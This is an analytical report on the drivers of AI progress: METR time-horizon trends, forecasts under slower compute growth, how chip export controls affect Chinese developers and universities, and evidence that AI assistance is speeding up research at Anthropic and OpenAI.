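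Success on METR's tasks is also a poor guide to the length of the ordinary work that AI can do reliably. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. At 80% reliability, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is rough, because Naam had to infer METR horizons from another capability index, and employees may have given the AI some impossible tasks. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. If that is right, the trend in METR's tasks overstates both the length of everyday research tasks that AI can do and how fast that length is growing.

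### Why the release date predicts so well

When METR first published its chart, some readers found it strange that models' horizons, plotted against their release dates, formed one straight line, because successive models had improved for different reasons. GPT-3 was much larger than its predecessor, GPT-3.5 had learned from human feedback, and o1 was the first reasoning model. The companies that built the early models were also far poorer and had little competition.

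The most convincing reply was that the date is a proxy for everything that grew along with it. Developers used more compute, more data and better methods every year, so almost any measure of performance would rise over time. To attribute the progress to time itself, someone would have to control for all these inputs and still find that the date had a large effect. Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart for the same reason.

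This explains why the line rises, but not why it is straight. Spending could have grown much faster once companies began to race each other, which would have bent the line upward. In fact the line did bend, since progress was about twice as fast from 2024 on. The early points are also too uncertain to show much about the line's shape. METR's estimate for GPT-3 is about eight seconds, but any value from four to 30 seconds would have looked roughly on trend, and 30 seconds would put GPT-3 about 13 months ahead of the trend. Some participants also thought that compute and research staff had grown at similar rates before and after the race began. If so, we would expect a straight line under the resource view.

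### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned the reply into a model. They start with the assumption that a model's horizon Y depends on its training compute C and on the quality of its methods A:

Y = F(A·C)

A multiplies compute, so a developer with methods twice as good gets the same result from half the compute. F can be any smooth function.

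For the methods, they use the research production function, but with compute as the only form of research effort:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β)·E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. As before, λ measures how strongly progress responds to effort, and β measures how much harder improvements become as methods get better.

The growth rate of the horizon is then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

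where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when A·C rises by 1%.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β)·E^λ. The growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, because this product falls when A grows faster than that and rises when A grows more slowly. With compute growing as fast as it has, the adjustment takes only months.

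Next, they assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute, so that both grow at the same rate g. Putting this into the equation for the horizon gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

In the data from 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If the model is right, γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to g, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

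Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. If compute grows 3.9-fold a year, then g = ln(3.9) = 1.36. The horizon then grows at a rate of 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × 1.36 = 1.20 a year, so it doubles every seven months. If g falls to 0.68, or about twofold growth a year, the doubling time becomes 14 months.

### What the evidence supports

A horizon that grew with time alone would have fitted the same data, so we cannot conclude from two steady trends that one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Each developer used nearly the same methods to train all the models in its family, so better methods cannot explain why the larger models did better.

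On a logarithmic scale, the horizon rose almost in a straight line with compute over about four orders of magnitude. After the team allowed for differences between model families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened a little for the largest models, possibly because Meta had trained models of every size on the same amount of text. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95%. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families and the team inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

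The comparison also shows only that more training compute lengthens the horizon when methods stay the same, which is the effect γ measures. It doesn't test whether more experimental compute leads to better methods. With λ/β at 0.95, this untested route accounts for 0.95/1.95, or 49%, of the assumed effect of compute. That part of the case for proportional growth depends on the production function being right.

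Strict proportionality fits the years since 2024 poorly. It implies that compute would have to grow about 14-fold a year to cut the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6, but Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models grew only about fivefold a year. Total research compute may have grown at a different rate from single training runs, but probably not 14-fold a year. Reinforcement learning probably made up much of the difference. Some forecasters expected this boost to fade during 2026, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute and companies could no longer increase it tenfold at little cost. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

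### The forecast under OpenAI's projected compute

To see what a slowdown would do, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its computing budget up to 2030, which The Information reported. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at the rate projected for 2029–2030. In this scenario, OpenAI's compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

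If computing growth slows, AI would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than on the current trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. For example, if the growth rate of task length halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later would slip by one year, and one due four years later would slip by four.

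The flattening for the largest models would lengthen the delays. When the team allowed γ to fall as compute grew, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. Faster progress has already made the projected dates for one-week tasks too late, at least for work that a computer can check. The length of a future delay still depends on how much progress slows when compute growth slows.

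### If AI can do the research itself

The most important assumption is that experimental compute is the only input to better methods. In this model, however capable an AI researcher becomes, it contributes nothing unless it also gets more compute for experiments. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and present their forecast as one for a world without such a singularity.

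They also tried a version in which human staff matter. It uses an estimate that labour accounts for about two thirds of the research input at OpenAI and compute for one third, and it lets staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year. The result changes little. It changes much more under the strong underlying-trend view:

| What drives better methods | Fall in horizon growth if compute growth halves | New doubling time, starting from 7 months |
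|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone | 50% | 14 months |
| Experimental compute and human staff | About 45% | About 13 months |
| Time alone | About 26% | About 9 months |

Even in the last case a slowdown in compute would hurt, because training runs would grow more slowly.

AI systems that do research could greatly change the second row. By the same estimates, total research labour, human and artificial, would have to grow more than sixfold a year to offset a halving of compute growth. No company can hire that fast, but one that runs many copies of a capable model might reach that rate. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR thinks AI's own research probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

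This calculation may overestimate how much AI labour can help, because the formula lets extra labour replace missing compute without limit. Researchers often cannot tell whether a new training method works until they run it, and the most valuable methods may show their advantage only in large runs. A million AI researchers sharing one small cluster would spend most of their time waiting for results. But better researchers may choose better experiments and need fewer of them. Nobody has measured how many experiments this could save, and the forecasts depend heavily on it.

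The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, uses a model in which AI does a growing share of the research. It forecasts an automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's whole coding staff, for 2030. In the model, the date moves to 2039 if compute stops growing in 2027. If compute stops growing in 2029, the delay is only about a year, because by then little progress is still needed to reach the automated coder and AI systems can do much of that work.

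A halt in computing growth would slow progress much more under the equations of Whitfill and colleagues than in the AI Futures model. Researchers would still have their existing chips, so methods would keep improving, but more and more slowly. With β = 1 and the other values as before, progress that used to take one year would take about ten. With β = 0.5, it would take about four. In the AI Futures model, the last year's worth of progress before the automated coder takes only about two years.

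In both models, compute is very important over the next few years. They differ on whether it stays important once AI can do research. If the AI Futures model is right, the distribution of compute matters most before then, and a country or company that falls behind in that period could lose far more than one that falls behind a few years later.

### Will compute growth slow?

Growth in training compute has so far come mainly from higher spending, which cannot keep multiplying for long. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on computing. If that grew 3.5-fold a year, as training costs have, it would reach $1.7 trillion a year by late 2029. Investors might pay that much if AI earned enough, but they would have to commit the money before they knew whether it would.

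Whitfill and colleagues also cite an argument by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho that compute growth will slow because lead times are increasing. A company can rent a few thousand chips quickly, but a very large data centre may need new power lines and even new chip factories, so the company has to commit years ahead without being sure there will be enough demand.

Electricity and chip production also limit the size of training runs. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and others at Epoch AI estimated that they would probably allow a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, 400 times the compute of Grok 4. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from mid-2025, it would reach that size in early 2029, around when OpenAI's projected growth slows.

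Total spending on computing showed no sign of slowing in 2026. Anthropic's computing bill has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2023, although much of that goes to serving customers. But the largest single training run in Epoch AI's records is still that of Grok 4, from mid-2025. Some companies may have trained larger models without disclosing it, but if the records are roughly right, the size of the largest run has not grown for more than a year, while the length of tasks AI can complete has kept doubling every few months.

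That is hard to reconcile with the assumption that training and experiments take fixed shares of a company's compute. Companies seem to have put more of their growing budgets into experiments, reinforcement learning and producing training data. Slower growth in the size of training runs may therefore do little to slow progress as long as total compute keeps growing. The test Whitfill and colleagues had in mind requires a slowdown in all the compute a leading company uses for research, which has not happened yet.

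## Unequal access to AI chips: Chinese laboratories and universities

No leading AI company has yet had to cut the compute it uses for research, but many other developers have worked for years with far less than the leaders have. The American government has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, and few universities can afford many of them. These groups work at the same time as the leaders and read the same papers, so comparing them on a given date gives an idea of how much the extra chips help. If resources drive progress, developers with fewer chips should be further behind. If progress comes mostly from better methods that spread to everyone, the gap should stay small.

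### What a tenth of the compute should cost

These predictions are closer together than they sound, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. In the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, a developer with the leader's methods but only 1/R of its compute scores k·ln R lower. If frontier capability rises by v a year, and the developer's compute grows as fast as the leader's, it will trail by this many years:

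lag = k·ln R / v

With their values of k = 0.168 and v = 0.55, a tenfold disadvantage costs 0.387/0.55 = 0.70 years, or a little over eight months. If new methods also reach the developer half a year late, the lag grows by about three months:

| Leader's compute relative to the follower's | Lag if methods spread at once | Lag if methods arrive six months late |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 months | 7 months |
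| 7 times | 7 months | 10 months |
| 10 times | 8 months | 12 months |
| 30 times | 12 months | 16 months |
| 100 times | 17 months | 20 months |

A constant ratio of compute produces a constant lag, so a steady lag is not evidence against the resource view. A lag much shorter than the one in the table would count against that view, as would a lag that stayed the same when the ratio changed a lot. The table's figures are rough. Ho and colleagues found values of k between 0.12 and 0.20 in different model families, and over that range a tenfold disadvantage in compute produces a lag of six to ten months.

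### The export controls

The Commerce Department first limited sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and a year later the department widened the rules, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which governed access to AI chips around the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

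That decision left an opening for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026), it is unclear how many chips they bought in the following year. The department closed the opening on May 31, 2026. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain that exporters now need a licence to sell to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is located. Policy had loosened in another respect that January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China.

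Chinese companies could still use chips they were not allowed to buy by renting them in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, treats this remote access as an export. Companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the rule requires licences for five more countries.

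The export controls are a better natural experiment than the growth in American spending, because officials imposed them mainly for military reasons and not because Chinese AI was doing badly. But there is hardly any data from before the controls for comparison. Epoch AI's capability index starts in January 2023, three months after the first controls, and Chinese companies had much less money for AI than American ones anyway. The index measures how far developers with fewer chips trail, but it can't be used to determine how much of the gap the controls caused.

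### Who has the chips

*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78% of what buyers added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the compute, about a seventh of the American total, because its companies rely more on weaker chips.

The differences between individual developers and sites can be larger. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest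 in the world.

Smuggling makes China's total compute uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute. Some of the evidence comes from trade records. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

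Without those chips, China would have a third less compute, which by the equation would add only about a month and a half to the lag. Renting is harder to allow for because nobody has published a good total for rented compute. If rented chips doubled the compute available to Chinese developers, losing them would add about two and a half months.

### How the gap has moved

Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. For each day, Epoch AI takes the score of the best Chinese model so far and finds how long ago the best American model was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. For example, the first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 appeared in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4. Since 2023, the gap has ranged from four to 14 months and averaged seven, which matches the table's figure for a sevenfold disadvantage.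 The match is partly luck, since national totals include many chips that no leading developer uses for training.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets similar results from its own tests, some of which it keeps secret so that developers cannot train on them:

| Period or model | Lag behind the American frontier | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
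| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI (2026) |
| GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |

The last row covers models from any country whose weights anyone can download, but most of the leading ones are Chinese. British government testers also found that open models were catching up, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They put the gap at six to ten months at the start of 2025 and at four to seven months more recently.

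The lag in months can shrink without the followers catching up in capability. In December 2025 the best Chinese model scored about 145 on Epoch's index, nine points behind the best American model at 154. The open models of early 2026 still trailed by eight points on average. The leaders had gained those eight points in four months, a rate of 24 points a year, compared with 14 a year in the period after September 2024. If the scores are comparable, the lag shrank mostly because the leaders were improving faster and so had passed the followers' level more recently.

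Reports that give the gap as a percentage make it look much smaller. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a July 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence report that put the gap at 6% in June. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. The Next Web (2026) presents a gap of 2.7% alongside private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, which makes it seem as if investing 23 times as much gave the United States almost no advantage.

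Such percentages depend heavily on which tests they include. On one set of high-school mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. When CAISI used a private test of translating programs into another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high as DeepSeek's. The choice of tests also explains why DeepSeek's published results implied a lag of only two months when CAISI found eight. CAISI is not disinterested, because it belongs to the government that imposed the controls, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

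The same caution applies to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it ranked third on a well-known independent index and, by Moonshot's own figures, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks. A joint test by the British and American governments found it well below the best American models at cybersecurity (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The test covered only that field, so it can't show how far behind Kimi K3 was overall.

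### What Chinese developers say about chips

Several Chinese developers have described chips as their main constraint. In a 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said that the company's problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model, from December 2025, said that the model's knowledge of the world was narrower than that of the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to fix this by using more. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

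Companies may exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak product or get help from the government, but they may also understate it to impress investors and customers. DeepSeek's remark about knowledge is the most useful of these statements because it is specific. It also fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, in which models that had only been pretrained already scored close to the best for their compute on tests of knowledge.

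### Copying the leaders

DeepSeek's models have nevertheless done better than their compute would suggest. By Epoch AI's figures, an experimental version of V3.2 from September 2025 used 3.8 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of a speculative estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released seven weeks earlier. The equation gives a lag of about ten months for a disadvantage of that size, but the model scored about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had six months earlier, in March. To make up the difference, DeepSeek would have needed to get about three times as much out of each operation as the leaders did.

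Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with little compute might do this. The first is to invent better methods than the leaders. Scarcity may encourage it to take risks on unusual ideas, and DeepSeek has devised some good ones. But testing ideas also takes compute, and methods that work better at larger scale help the leaders most. American companies also pay more, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, produced the Transformer, the main scaling laws and the first reasoning models.

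Copying methods is easier. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers built reasoning models within months. DeepSeek's R1 used perhaps a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Academics had limited public information about AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, but came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. Copying still takes time, since a new training run might last three months. American companies can also copy Chinese methods. MiniMax and Zhipu AI used much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they could not get everything they needed from other people's work.

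A developer can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. This costs far less than discovering by trial and error how to produce those answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, later made a similar accusation against Moonshot.

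Experiments with R1 give some idea of what distillation can and can't do. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models that Alibaba had released:

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics test (MATH) | Graduate-level science test (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled model | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled model | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
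| Distilled model | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's skill in mathematics but lost most of its ability in science, where random guessing would score 25%. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer match broad capabilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. That agrees with the threefold saving inferred above for DeepSeek, although one model and a speculative estimate for GPT-5 are weak evidence.

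Copying makes the gap a poor measure of how much compute contributes to overall progress, because matching a capability takes much less compute than reaching it first. American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index. A Chinese model that arrives seven months later shows that a developer can follow with much less compute, but it may exist on that date only because an American company used far more compute to get there first.

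### Universities

Most universities have far less compute than the Chinese companies. In early 2024 Stanford's natural language processing group had 68 AI chips for all of its work, the Washington Post reported, while Meta was aiming to acquire 350,000. The group is only one part of Stanford, but training runs show a similar difference. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI built OLMo 2 with the University of Washington and New York University, and training the 13-billion-parameter version took 4.6 × 10^23 operations. Grok 3, which xAI released seven weeks later, took about 760 times as many. The equation gives a lag of about two years for that ratio.

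Universities released most of the important machine-learning models until 2014, but in 2022 companies released 32 and universities three, according to the 2023 edition of Stanford's AI Index. Salaries contributed to this shift, as did access to chips. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70% of new AI PhDs go directly to companies.

Small groups can still come close to the leaders on some tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a later OLMo model achieved results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and credits careful selection of training data. But OLMo's developers also used distillation, so some of the model's ability came from larger models.

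*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) has the best evidence on whether scarcity changed what academics study. It estimates how much compute a topic needs by counting words related to computing power in paper abstracts. Academic-only teams wrote a smaller share of the papers on topics with more of these words. In language modelling, a 10% increase in such words was associated with a 2.76% fall in that share. Between 2012 and 2021, the words became more common by an average of 17.8% in academic abstracts and 33.0% in company abstracts. Academics moved toward questions that need less compute and toward studying models that companies had already trained and released.

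These are correlations, and the shift may have causes other than a lack of chips. If researchers who like training large models move to companies, academic papers will change even if the remaining academics keep the same topics. Academics may also choose to avoid questions that companies are already working on. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) mentions this possibility and cites research suggesting that this division of labour can make both sides more productive. A better test would compare academics who won a grant of computing time with those who narrowly missed one.

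Interviews from before large language models suggest a weaker effect. In *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), one researcher said that companies' interest in the field had changed the direction of very few academic projects. Academic topics may therefore have changed mostly after 2016, when the largest training runs became too expensive for universities.

Academics have also produced methods that need little compute to invent but help everyone who trains large models. In 2022 researchers at Stanford published FlashAttention, which speeds up Transformers by moving less data between parts of a chip's memory, and AI companies soon adopted it. A university without a large cluster can therefore still affect how fast the most advanced models improve.

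### Speed, direction, or only who gets there first?

The division of chips between the United States and China has probably affected who builds the leading models much more than how fast the frontier moves. By the equation, if American companies had owned China's tenth of the world's compute as well as their own 72%, the frontier would have reached each level of capability only about two weeks sooner. If the two countries had shared their chips equally, American developers would have had 41% of the world's compute and reached each level about two months later. The delay might have been twice as long if running fewer experiments had also slowed the discovery of new methods.

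How chips are divided among laboratories could matter more. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they rent much of it to a few AI developers. If a hundred equal laboratories had shared the chips now used by about five, each would have had a twentieth as many, and the frontier would be about 11 months behind where it is. Moravec made the same case for concentration in the 1990s. The weakness in both versions is that a hundred laboratories might find methods that five would miss.

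The scarcity of chips seems to have influenced the direction of research, though how much is uncertain. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and government policy have pushed Chinese developers to compete on things other than the highest capability, such as low cost. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek may have worked on efficiency because it had few chips, but a company trying to win customers from richer rivals would have had good reason to do so anyway.

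## AI that helps to build AI: faster progress at Anthropic and OpenAI

The comparisons so far treat researchers and chips as inputs that people supply, and capability as the result. That distinction no longer works well inside the leading AI companies, where models write most of the code and do a growing share of the research. A better model does work that would otherwise require new employees, so gains in capability add to the labor available for further gains. The chip industry had a weaker version of this loop, since cheaper chips gave engineers cheaper computers to design with, but people still did the designing.

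If capability grows faster because models do more of the research, either view could explain it. The faster growth looks like an underlying trend because nobody has to hire more people. But it also depends on resources, since the models and the experiments they propose run on chips that somebody had to buy. The key question is how far AI labour can speed up progress without more compute.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

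The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR researchers, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, were at Anthropic from mid-August to late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

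METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included, which METR says could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

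According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR guessed that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the details could help competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions.

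Anthropic's earlier reporting gives some reason to want the full evidence. The public version of its August risk report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and noted that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

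The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that AI has plausibly caused. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company's mid-July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed a low catastrophic risk. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock offering, Anthropic said it had met the policy's threshold based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

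### Did something else speed Anthropic up?

The timing suggests another cause. Epoch AI dates the acceleration that came with reasoning models to April 2024, after which the best score on its index rose 90% faster. Commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, which then had the best models. Anthropic's models only began to improve faster in late 2025, also at about twice their earlier rate. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's acceleration, because the assistants were not yet good enough. Anthropic's could therefore have the same cause as OpenAI's, a shift to large-scale reinforcement learning that Anthropic made later.

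This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with the results of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, which came out in February 2025 and scored 7.6 points higher than its predecessor at the same pretraining loss. Anthropic was evidently gaining from reinforcement learning months before its trend changed, though perhaps on a smaller scale. The next year or two should help to settle the matter, because progress should keep accelerating if ever better models are driving it, but continue at its new rate if the cause was a single change of method.

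A larger model may explain another part of the faster progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR argues against a jump with no change in slope. According to Mowshowitz, a jump alone is possible for the models Anthropic has released, but not once the chart includes its internal ones. If there was both a jump and a steeper slope, AI's help in building AI would account for less than a full doubling of the pace.

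### OpenAI's pretraining losses

On November 22, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence: its pretraining losses. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) presents them and proposes limits based on them. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains how the loss is calculated. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed.

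GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token is exp(−loss), so it rose from 37% to 40%. A later model with a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain analysed these losses for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one year at the new rate.

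The break could be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change may have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it does not explain the break, which came two years later.

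gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may therefore have solved its pretraining problems, used the methods that its human researchers had found in the meantime, and then trained larger models on chips it already had. By gw's estimate, the next big improvement followed five or six months later, which leaves enough time for a training run of three or four months.

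The long flat stretch before the break supports this. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, almost three years older. AI help may have contributed too, and more data would help to tell these explanations apart:

| Explanation for the faster fall | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| An artefact of the test | Losses for the same models on larger and more varied sets of text |
| Larger training runs | Losses plotted against training compute |
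| Two years of stored-up human research | The dates when researchers found the methods used in the new models |
| Help from AI | How fast the loss keeps falling once the stored-up methods run out |

Raschka has asked for the plot against training compute. If the new models lie on the same line as the old ones, larger training runs explain the break. If they fall below it, better methods or data must have contributed, though the plot would not show whether people or AI had found them. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

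Even a correct measure of pretraining covers only part of progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best open models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If this also holds at the leading companies, roughly half of their progress would continue without any improvement in loss. Loss could therefore improve seven times as fast while capability sped up much less.

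### How much faster do researchers have to work?

AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the rate of progress. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through better methods and larger training runs. If methods used to supply a share s of the growth, and training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast for total growth to double. That is 2.5 to 3 times as fast if s is between one half and two thirds.

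Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that research labour, human and artificial (L), and the compute used for experiments (E) matter about equally, so the rate of improvement is proportional to L^0.5·E^0.5. If E does not change, L must be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. To allow for uncertainty in METR's result, Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speed-up in methods, which requires four to nine times as much labour.

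That would be enough only at the start, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Suppose labour, experimental compute and the efficiency of methods had each doubled every year, and β, which measures how much harder improvement becomes, is 1. For methods to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must first jump 6.25-fold (2.5²). Methods then become 5.7 times as efficient each year (2^2.5). To sustain this while experimental compute still only doubles, labour must grow 16-fold a year, since the square root of 16 × 2 is 5.7.

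Cotra therefore guesses that AI now has to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Employees informally estimate about 12 times, but such estimates deserve little weight on their own. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR's earlier research also showed that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

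### Where the compute goes

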